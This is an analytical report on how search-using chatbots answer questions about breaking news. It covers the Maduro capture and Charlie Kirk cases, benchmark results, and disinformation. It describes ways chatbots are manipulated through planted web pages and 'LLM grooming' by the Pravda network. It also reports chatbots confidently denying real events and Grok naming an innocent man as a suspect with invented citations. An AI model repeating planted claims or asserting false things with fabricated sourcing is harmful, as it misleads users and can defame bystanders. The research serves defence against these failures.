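Always searching also has drawbacks. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote descriptions from memory, search worsened 32% of the 150 good ones and improved 44% of the 350 weaker ones. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search generally improves answers to answerable questions but makes models worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. Many questions are unanswerable in the first hours of a controversy, because nobody yet knows who was responsible or how many people died.

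Researchers have tried two ways to improve how models decide whether to search. *AdaSearch* (2025) makes the decision a separate step before answering, in which the model must reason about whether it knows enough and output yes or no. Wu and colleagues train a small classifier on the numbers a model computes internally while reading a question. For six open models, the classifier generally predicted the need for a search better than the models' own reports did.

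Both methods test whether the model can answer from its training data, which may be the wrong test for a post-cutoff controversy. A model with old data can confidently name whoever was president of Venezuela when that data was collected. A classifier could perhaps learn that facts about office-holders go out of date more often than facts about chemistry, but it would need training examples in which confident answers had become outdated.

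### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that American forces had captured the president of Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. Within hours, the White House had confirmed the operation, but many of the pictures on social media were fakes, according to the European Broadcasting Union's fact check *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*.

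That same morning, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of the technology magazine WIRED, asked four chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and insisted that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. It suggested that Barrett had been confused by sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or talk of sanctions and criminal charges.

Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". It said Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and attributed contrary claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

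The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's Gemini did not make this mistake. The event had happened that morning, too recently to be in any model's training data, so the two chatbots almost certainly got it right by searching.

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, something about the wording or context had led the system to use less computing power on the question, so the answer may have come from stale data. This failure happens at the first step of routing, before the model evaluates anything. A filter of this kind may withhold resources from the breaking news questions that need them, because a startling claim about a head of state resembles the bait in a scam.

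On 5 January, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT WIRED's question again, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about the capture and reported that most of them answered accurately.

The Tow Center concluded that the original problem was inconsistent routing. OpenAI could hardly have retrained the model in two days, so outdated training data alone cannot explain the change. But a single retest leaves several explanations possible. The routing may vary by chance, in which case some people who asked on 3 January got the right answer. Or the volume of coverage and questions may have changed how the system treated the subject.

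OpenAI may also have patched the error. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about Barrett's test, and the problem seemed to be gone. He believes AI companies employ many people to quietly patch such errors one at a time. His only evidence in this case is the timing, which also fits the other explanations. Asking the same question 20 times on the first morning would have shown whether chance alone could explain the change.

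If chance determined whether ChatGPT searched the web, the same odds apply to later questions about other events. If employees fixed the problem by hand, ChatGPT's later success is weak evidence of how it will handle an event they haven't noticed yet.

### Expected behaviour or product defect?

WIRED described the errors as "expected behavior", because the models' training data had ended long before. The ChatGPT model it used had a cutoff of September 2024. Marcus, whom WIRED quoted, likewise said that a language model on its own is stuck in the past. The Tow Center objected that this explanation shifts the responsibility to users. It argued that when a company advertises web search as a way to stay current, failing to search on a plain question about current events is "a product defect".

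WIRED's argument accounts for the content of the wrong answers, which match what a model trained on data up to September 2024 would contain about Maduro. It does not account for why search corrected the error in two of the chatbots but not in the other two. Claude and Gemini also run on frozen models, as did ChatGPT when it answered correctly on 5 January.

The Tow Center's argument that these failures are defects depends on what each company had promised. It fits Perplexity well, because Perplexity promised that its content is "sourced from the Web in real time" and, by its own account, gave this question reduced treatment. OpenAI promised only that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", which allows for some wrong choices. But a question about the capture of a president clearly calls for a search, and most customers would expect ChatGPT to run one.

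An error can be predictable and still be a defect. Kale's results suggest that even in 2026, models will not search for several per cent of questions about changed facts, and companies can measure such rates before release. WIRED's warning is still useful to readers, who can check whether a reply cites any sources. Answers based on a search usually include links, so a flat denial without any may well be based on training data alone. But it is unreasonable to expect every user to know this, especially when the chatbot has just told them that they have been misled.

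The Tow Center was arguably too generous in calling Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it included the words "as of late 2025". Those words apply to Maduro's presidency. The answer's opening claim, that no invasion leading to his capture had taken place, was undated and false.

### Anthropic's test on the midterm elections

On 24 April, three months after the Maduro case, Anthropic published *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which reports a test of how often its models search the web when asked about the American midterm elections in November. The test used more than 200 questions about candidates, voting procedures, polls, dates and important races, each in three wordings. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Anthropic concluded that people who ask about the midterms are "consistently routed to up-to-date information".

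The rates are similar to those in Kale's test, and the three wordings are a sensible precaution because phrasing can matter a lot. Not every missing search is an error. For example, American law fixes the date of the midterms years in advance, so a model can give it from memory. Anthropic did not publish the results by topic, so the roughly 50 questions that Opus 4.7 answered without searching may have been harmless ones about dates or more serious ones about who was running.

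The examples Anthropic published are favourable to the models. All three ask about candidates and contain both "2026" and "midterm". A model trained in 2025 was trained on plenty of text that treats these elections as a future event, which is another reason to search. The capture of Maduro, by contrast, was not a scheduled event that people had written about in advance. The test also counts searches, not correct answers. All three questions are neutral, and none assumes something startling, such as a candidate's arrest, that would look false to a model with older data.

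Anthropic could write this test because it knew months ahead that the elections would take place. Nobody can write test questions about an unforeseen controversy until it happens, and by then people are already asking about it. A score of 92% on the midterms therefore doesn't establish how well a model would do on an unforeseen scandal.

A company can get closer by continually testing its routing on fresh news. Pathirage and Srijomkwan generated their questions automatically from two days of articles, and Kale supplies a program that updates the answers as the facts change. A daily test could turn that morning's most surprising headlines into questions without time words, some of which presuppose the event. It could also include invented events, to check that the model searches before treating them as real. This test would have had a good chance of exposing the Maduro failure that day, though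 only after the first users had run into it.

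## How well search answers questions about new events

A chatbot that searches the web can still give a wrong answer. Errors can arise when it writes the query, when the search engine ranks pages, and when the model reads those pages, reconciles them with one another and with what it learned in training, and writes the reply.

A model can find the right answer through search and still fail to reconcile it with conflicting results. One question in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the two-week test from February 2026, asked for the budget per episode of Heated Rivalry, a Canadian television series. BBC News had reported less than 5 million Canadian dollars, or 3.6 million American dollars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched and found four other pages. Two gave the same limit of 5 million, Wikipedia gave just under 3 million, and a student newspaper gave "about $3.6 million".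 The model answered 3.6 million Canadian dollars, choosing the newspaper's figure as the most specific. The newspaper probably meant American dollars, in which case three of the four pages supported the right answer.

### Where a search goes wrong

A query can send the search in the wrong direction from the start. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query with the wrong date. A model that treats the end of its training data as the present could easily add last year's date to a question about this week's dispute.

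Search ranking fails when older pages appear above newer ones, and the choice of search engine makes a large difference. Hu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 144 questions about facts that change quickly. It answered 70.1% correctly with OpenAI's own search tool, 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. With no search it scored 48.6%, higher than with Tavily or DuckDuckGo. But Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, improved with every search tool tested, from 16.7% without search to at least 31.9%.

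A model can also misread a page, for example by reporting a proposed measure as enacted. It can also give an answer that differs from what it found. When asked which department houses India's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 correctly named the Cabinet Secretariat in its explanation but selected the Ministry of External Affairs from the list of answers.

The links in a written answer are a poor guide to its accuracy, so a reader still has to open them. In the February test, GPT-5 cited at least one source in 97.8% of its replies but ranked fifth of six in accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of replies, and ranked third. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a 2025 comparison of eight AI search engines, found all of them bad at citing news.

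### Two weeks of BBC news

Mirac Suzgun, Emily Shen and colleagues ran the February test from the 9th to the 22nd. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six regional BBC services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day for each service, or 2,100 in total. Each question was about a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and had five answer choices. Six models answered all the questions at the same time, each using its own company's search tools.

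| Model | All six languages | English (US and Canada) | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

These are high scores for news that was usually less than a day old. When other researchers introduced a similar test in 2022, the best systems with search scored about 60%. GPT-5's score may understate what ChatGPT could do in February, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months earlier.

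Models answered much more accurately when given a list of five possible answers. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues asked that day's questions both with and without the list. On 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with the list to about 70% or 71% without it, depending on which of three models did the grading. The drop was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22 for GPT-4o mini. Part of the drop may come from models that abstained, because the graders marked replies such as "I could not find" as wrong. The free-response figure is still closer to what people would get, since they don't normally give a chatbot five options.

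With search switched off, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4 lost the most and GPT-5 the least. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, and a simple correction for guessing is

share answered without guessing = (score − 0.2) ÷ 0.8.

This gives an accuracy of 39% to 51% without search, which is high for events the models had no record of. The researchers point out that much of each day's news concerns people and situations the models already know, so a model can often infer the likeliest answer. Some of the correct answers with search were probably inferred too, so a score of 95% doesn't mean that search found the right fact 95% of the time.

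### The lower scores in Hindi

Every model did worst in Hindi, even though the models wrote it fluently. The average was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of English, so the problem is not a general weakness outside English.

The researchers trace most of the gap to retrieval. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, while English-language maritime pages gave 10% to 12%, and GPT-5 answered 10%. Models from all four companies made similar substitutions, which suggests their search systems share this weakness.

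Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the models answered questions about these less accurately in every language. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust their results to the user's location, so someone in Delhi might get more Hindi pages. But models would have the same difficulty with a controversy that only regional newspapers have covered, because there may be no English pages about it, or only pages about something slightly different.

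### Finding the page or weighing the evidence

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. All three agreed on 54.5% of them, so the shares are approximate.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Share |
|---|---|
| No sufficiently relevant page found | 38.8% |
| Relevant page found, but with different details | 32.7% |
| Correct information, but a faulty answer format | 9.2% |
| The model's own reasoning replaced the evidence | 8.2% |
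| Fact attached to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| Right page misread | 3.3% |
| Wrong period or outdated information | 1.8% |
| Qualifier lost, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Suzgun and colleagues count the first two rows as retrieval errors, for a total of 71.5%. They conclude that better search would help more than better models.

The second row needs some caution because the test always treated the BBC's figure as the correct answer. One question asked how much the United States had collected in tariffs the previous year, which the BBC had reported as 240 billion dollars. Gemini 3 Pro found estimates of 240, 264, 287 and 320 billion from different organisations and chose 320 billion. Another question asked for the average audience of the television series Dawson's Creek. The BBC gave about six million, while Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season.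 Both answers are wrong under the test's rules, but neither is obviously false. Disputes over numbers are common in real controversies, and a good reply would tell the reader that the sources disagree.

Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about retrieval in October 2026. They examined failures by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, first checking whether the search results contained the information needed. If not, another model judged whether the query or the search engine was at fault. If the information was there, the original model answered again using only the right pages. If it still failed, it had misinterpreted them. If it succeeded, the researchers added the other pages back, and a failure then meant those pages had distracted it.

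For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures included an error after retrieval and 27.8% included an error before it (a single failure could include both). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was the main problem. The percentages fit totals of only 18 and 26 failures, so the exact values mean little, but the difference between later and earlier errors is too large to be chance.

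The disagreement probably comes from the kinds of questions asked. Suzgun and colleagues asked about articles published hours earlier, when there were few pages on the subject and the main difficulty was finding one. Hu and colleagues asked about matters such as who currently holds a record, where years of older answers remain online. Nearly half of their questions also came from a collection whose creators had made it harder until leading models consistently failed. The two groups also classify errors differently. Hu and colleagues would probably count the mistake about Heated Rivalry as distraction, since the search had found the right figure.

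In the first hours of a controversy, the right page may not exist or may rank too low in the search results. A month later, the results are likely to include early reports, corrections and articles about similar disputes, and the model has to work out which ones still apply.

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini a fixed set of pages for each question. The model scored 70.8% with only the right pages and 64.6% with outdated ones added. Its score fell to 55.6% when some of the extra pages answered a slightly different question, for example about the United States instead of the whole world. Many of those pages were newer than the right one, so choosing the latest page no longer worked. Planted falsehoods lowered the score further. The model also relied too much on dates. When the researchers swapped the dates of right and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy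 fell by 7.3 points.

### False premises in searched questions

Search should help a model detect a false premise, because the pages it finds can contradict the user. Suzgun and colleagues tested this with 100 questions based on four days of American and Canadian news. For each question, they changed one fact in a true story. For example, the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson had died at 84, but they wrote that his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., had died at that age and asked for the dead man's birth name. GPT-5 gave the son's full name and did not mention that he was alive.

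The four models in this test scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions. The altered questions had six options, so guessing would score about 17%.

| Model | Correct answers to altered questions | False premises flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best at detecting false premises, but Grok 4 gave the most correct answers. Grok 4 must have answered at least 11 questions correctly without flagging a false premise, and Claude must have flagged at least 32 and then chosen a wrong answer. The researchers explain this by treating error detection and finding the right answer as partly separate abilities. Grok 4's search often led it to the right facts even when it missed the error. Claude often detected the error but could not find the correct alternative, or chose the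 wrong option anyway.

The scoring probably contributed too. In the published examples, the correct choice was always the sixth option, which was either "insufficient information" or "none of the above". One question asked what percentage of Project 2025's policies the White House had begun or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation. The BBC had reported 53% but attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A model that corrected the attribution and then chose 53% would have been marked wrong, even though its answer would have helped the user. A model that found no figure from the Heritage Foundation could have chosen "insufficient information" and been marked right without noticing the mistake. For someone who has misremembered the news, the share of false premises a model flags is a more useful measure than its score.

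GPT-5's 19% score therefore doesn't mean that it would mislead four out of five people who get a detail wrong. The researchers treat the result as suggestive because it covers four days, one language and one way of inserting errors. But GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises, which can't be due to the scoring.

Chatbots did much better in August 2026, when the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six of them. The testers asked 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked these stories and did better than four search engines, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. In one question, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact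 shelled. Every chatbot caught the error, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

The later chatbots may be better, but the kind of falsehood also matters. Journalists and fact-checkers publish rebuttals of widely shared propaganda, which a search can find, but they don't write articles to correct one user's mistake, such as thinking Jesse Jackson's son is dead after confusing the two men.

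### How far the BBC test can be trusted

Search engines index the BBC well and other outlets often repeat its stories, so results for a smaller outlet would probably be worse. But the BBC restricts AI companies' web crawlers. Grok 4 attributed its answers to BBC articles 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 did so 0.2% of the time, and Claude never did. A model's score may therefore depend partly on how its company treats these restrictions.

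Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the questions, also scored highest, but its 0.6-point lead is too small to mean much. No human readers answered the same questions for comparison. The questions covered ordinary news, most of it undisputed, and each stated the current date, which removed a common source of confusion for the models. Companies have since released newer versions of all these models. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), by Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, is designed to stay current by regularly generating new questions from recent articles. Many of its questions take several searches to answer.

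### When memory and the page disagree

A model trained on data from 2022 would name Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister, while a news page from early 2026 would name Keir Starmer. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) uses this example to show why no simple rule works for choosing between a model's memory and its search results. Searching is useless if the model always keeps the answer it remembers, but a model that always accepts what a page says will repeat any errors on it.

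In an early measurement, *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave models questions together with a text, sometimes after changing the answer it contained. They looked at cases in which either the model's remembered answer or the text's answer was right, but not both.

| Model | Adopted the text when only the text was right | Adopted the text when only the memory was right |
|---|---|---|
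| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |

The first column shows that these models usually accepted a correct update, which is encouraging for questions about post-cutoff events. The second column shows the drawback that models can also accept wrong texts, and GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for one in most cases. The models differed much more in how often they rejected wrong texts than in how often they accepted correct ones.

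*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) tested models, including GPT-4, on disputed yes-or-no questions for which web pages support both sides. The models had to answer using only the texts they were given. They favoured texts that closely matched the question and paid little attention to signs of credibility. This is a weakness in a controversy, because a partisan page often addresses the exact question more directly than a careful news report does.

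Later work helps explain when a model keeps its old answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments. In one from 2021, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and the model kept its remembered answer 47% of the time. In one from 2024, they supplied fluent text written to support a different answer, and models followed it 96% of the time. The quality of the text seems to account for the difference. The amount of text also matters. In an experiment with 50 to 100 passages per question, models fell back on memory less than 3.6% of the time. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models rely on memory for well-known facts and defer to the text when their confidence is low.

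Newer models can still be misled by false text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge while a plausible text contradicted it, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7%. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models could ignore less plausible passages more easily in such tasks. Small models are even more vulnerable. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answered 2,350 questions after receiving a misleading passage. They repeated its false answer 59.6% of the time and gave the right answer from memory only 4.3% of the time.

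Researchers disagree about how easily models update facts that change over time, which matter most for events after a cutoff. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to update these facts. One possible reason is that the training data contain several versions of each. But *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) compares DynamicQA, the dataset behind that result, with MULAN, whose creators found changing facts easier to update than fixed ones. The datasets differ in their questions and measurements, so neither result is conclusive.

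How new information reaches the model may also matter. Storyboard18 reports that Gemini 3 rejected the news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches that Andrej Karpathy showed it to prove that the year was 2025. It accepted the date after it could search for itself. There is some reason for a model to give less weight to material from users, since they can fake screenshots. But Gemini 3 Pro sometimes dismissed its own search results too.

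Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models give more weight to better sources. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news site had given a number that was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the correct value. Of nearly 670,000 trials, the models kept a correct first answer in 28.3% and abandoned one in 8.2%. In the remaining trials their first answer was wrong, and they moved towards the truth in 21.3% of all trials, moved away from it in 22.1% and did not change their answer in 20.1%. Most of the claims were false by design, so the models would do better with ordinary news pages.

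GPT-5 did best, keeping its correct answers against false claims 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.2's fall to 33.7% came in a harder test, because a fluent passage is harder to reject than the bare number from a news site that GPT-5 was shown.

The site's reliability made almost no difference to how far the models changed their answers. The correlation between the two was 0.03 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), compared with 0.07 for the site's popularity. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards the truth but no better at favouring reliable sites. The models could partly tell which sites were reliable, since their own ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with established ones. When they were told to rate the site before answering, reliability had more influence, but its correlation with the size of the change rose only to 0.089.

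The models also made the best use of outside claims on subjects where their first answers were already accurate. The questions covered trivia and statistics, not breaking news, but the pattern suggests that models may use outside claims less well on events after their training cutoff, where their first answers are least likely to be right.

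## When the first reports are false or missing

A chatbot that searches in the first hours of a controversy may find nothing useful, or only rumours. Officials have said little by then, witnesses disagree, and reporters are still checking what they have heard. People who invent or pass on rumours often publish first because they don't check.

### Data voids

Researchers described this problem in search engines years before chatbots commonly searched the web. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines a data void as a search term for which there is little or no relevant information, or only deeply problematic information. One of its examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Searches for it returned mostly pages that software generates for every town in the country. Anyone could have easily pushed a new page about the town to the top of the results, but hardly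 anyone would have seen it.

A void becomes harmful when an event makes many people search at once. Few people searched for Sutherland Springs until November 2017, when a gunman opened fire in a Baptist church there. People exploiting the sudden interest used Twitter and Reddit to connect the town, and soon the gunman's name, to Antifa, a loose left-wing movement. Within hours the false association had reached the first page of search results and the autocomplete suggestions. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut the headline short, so readers saw only the claim that Antifa was responsible.

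Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages doesn't solve the problem, because new ones can easily replace them, so someone has to publish good ones. The Assembly Fellowship (2020), a research programme, compared search trends with news coverage and Wikipedia edits and found that news reports quickly fill the voids around sudden events, while voids around obscure terms persist and slowly collect problematic content. But many people ask their questions before the void fills. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that journalists could not compete with people who fabricated stories during breaking news, and that search engines at the time never told users when there was too little information.

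A chatbot can tell users that, which gives it an advantage over a list of links. But it usually writes one fluent answer, so users may not notice when the only sources were two blogs and a forum. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a single planted page on an otherwise uncovered subject appeared in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. It appeared in 31% of 504 answers, and invented claims tied to recent events were the most likely to be included. When a chatbot used or cited the page, it gave no warning 73% of the time. Sceptical questions drew more warnings, but neither asking sceptically nor using a different chatbot clearly reduced how often the page appeared.

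The researchers chose subjects with no competing pages and put the invented claim into the question, so the 31% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots get the news wrong. When they attached one of the claims to a heavily covered story, the claim appeared in only one of nine answers. That is a single case, but it fits the idea that plentiful coverage protects against planted pages. When the paper appeared in October 2026, GPT-5.2, the ChatGPT version tested, was about ten months old.

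### Websites aimed at chatbots

Some publishers fill data voids on purpose. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The group calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

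The network's pages could reach a chatbot's answers through training data or through search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found some of them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. Their presence there may affect future models, but of the two routes, only search can give an existing model new claims about a controversy that arose after its training cutoff.

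In *AI and Data Voids*, McKenzie Sadeghi (2025), an editor at the news-rating company NewsGuard, gives an example of this. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that it had killed a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Before the story, there was little online about anyone with that name except an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so the false reports had almost no competition. Chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated the Russian claim.

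Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had done so a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) criticises that test for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and mixing claims that the chatbots repeated with claims they had flagged as disinformation. It reports a separate test of 416 answers, collected from four chatbots in April 2025. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% mentioned a Pravda site, usually with a caution. Almost all the mentions came in response to questions about narrow details that the mainstream press had not covered.

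The researchers conclude that information gaps explain these mentions better than manipulation does, but the two explanations overlap. A propagandist who invents a pilot both creates the gap and fills it, and a page planted for this purpose would appear only in response to narrow questions. The researchers' results do count against the broader fear that large amounts of propaganda change what chatbots say about well-covered subjects. Sadeghi's evidence does too, since nearly all the chatbots NewsGuard tested correctly described the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha as a Russian atrocity.

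Openly state-run outlets may be a more common source than the Pravda network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined 300 answers from four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. About 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded material supporting a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the 300 answers came from the Pravda network. These figures count citations, and an answer can cite a source while disputing it.

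Blocking the sites by address has limited value. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots no longer cited the Pravda network but still repeated Russian disinformation, which they now took from other unreliable websites.

An individual without a government's resources can also fill a gap in the information available online. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes how the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a web page that declared him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Claude did not. Almost nobody searches for this subject, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, so Germain's page had no competition.

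### The killing of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The New York Times opened a live page that afternoon, but the authorities did not name a suspect until 12 September. In the meantime, many people on the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, about the shooting.

Grok first denied the shooting. When a user asked whether Kirk could have survived, it answered "Yes, he survives this one easily", according to Futurism. Another user objected that the bullet had hit Kirk in the neck, and Grok replied that the footage was a meme video with edited effects. Later it acknowledged that official statements had confirmed his death, but by the next morning it was again describing Kirk as alive and the reports as satire. CBS News found a dozen posts from the day after the killing in which Grok said he was alive.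 In other posts, it called the FBI's reward offer a hoax or described the reports of his death as conflicting.

Grok also named an innocent man as the suspect. An account posing as a Fox television station in Reno had published the name and photograph of a 77-year-old retired banker, who was in Toronto at the time of the shooting. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes a reply in which Grok called him the alleged suspect, citing "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of the three had reported this. Grok later described him as "falsely accused", according to Reuters' *Rumors, misinformation about Charlie Kirk killing rampant on social media* (2025), but by then thousands of posts had blamed him. CBS News counted 10 posts in which Grok identified the wrong person.

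Perplexity's automated account on X made similar mistakes. It described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario", said Kirk was still alive, and suggested that a White House statement about his death was fabricated. Google's AI Overviews named the last person to question Kirk at the event as the person the FBI was looking for. The error was gone by the following morning.

Another AI Overview falsely said that a Ukrainian database of perceived enemies had listed Kirk in 2024. Pro-Kremlin sources then cited the summary as evidence. A chatbot's mistake can thus help fill a void in search results, and other systems may find it when they search.

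### Explaining the errors in the Kirk case

Screenshots and surviving posts show what the chatbots wrote, but not whether they searched or which pages they found, so any explanation of their answers beyond what the companies have said is inference. X did not answer CBS News's questions. Perplexity said its X account lagged behind improvements to its main product, and removed the account. Google said its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context.

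A data void could plausibly explain the wrong suspect. For two days nobody outside the investigation could name the right person, so any post that gave a name was likely to be wrong. The impostor account may also explain why Grok mentioned Fox News. It doesn't explain the mentions of CNN or The New York Times, which the model most likely added because reports of this kind usually cite such outlets. Google's error looks different, since the man it named was at the event and accurate reports mentioned him. The system probably attributed a fact about the gunman to the wrong person.

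Grok denied the death on 11 September, when official statements and news reports were easy to find, so missing information can't explain the error. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that these systems estimate how likely an event is and may pick up on doubts circulating online. Grok may also have answered some questions without searching, as ChatGPT appears to have done when it denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro four months later. The posts around a question could have influenced Grok too, because many people on X were joking about the video or calling it fake.

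Grok's reversal is easier to explain. The model does not change between conversations, so a correction in one reaches others only if the company's software supplies it. The next person to ask gets a new answer based on a different question, different surrounding posts and perhaps a different search. Grok seemed to change its mind, but it was probably giving a series of unconnected replies. Users may have expected it to remember a death from one day to the next, as a human fact-checker would.

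The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* reports that companies have also trained chatbots to answer more questions than they used to, and that NewsGuard's regular audits link this change to more frequent errors. On 11 September, the police had not said who shot Kirk, and an accurate chatbot would have told users so.

### Full Fact's trial

The Kirk case shows that these errors happen but not how long they last. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began collecting evidence on this in February 2026. Before publishing each fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that an ordinary reader might ask about the claim. They put the question to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, then asked it again after publication.

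In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Each entry covers one claim, and several models often got the same claim wrong. Counting every model named in the list gives 60 wrong answers before publication:

| Model | Claims it got wrong before publication | Errors listed after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
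| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so these numbers can't give an error rate. They do allow a rough comparison between models, and Grok did much worse than the others.

At least 27 of the 33 claims were about a picture or video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Four of the five models misidentified footage of a September 2025 march as showing a march from May 2026. Search helps less with such questions because a text search finds an answer only if someone has already written about that particular image.

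Accurate news can make the problem worse. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users asking Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after an alleged Iranian strike. Grok repeatedly said the video appeared real, citing live reports from CBS News, CNN and Newsweek as support. The reports were factual, but they didn't show that the video was genuine.

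Many answers in Full Fact's trial improved after publication. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture later got it right. Grok stopped saying that an AI-generated image of burning ambulances was real, and a Gemini model dropped a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins confronting Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both models cited Full Fact's articles.

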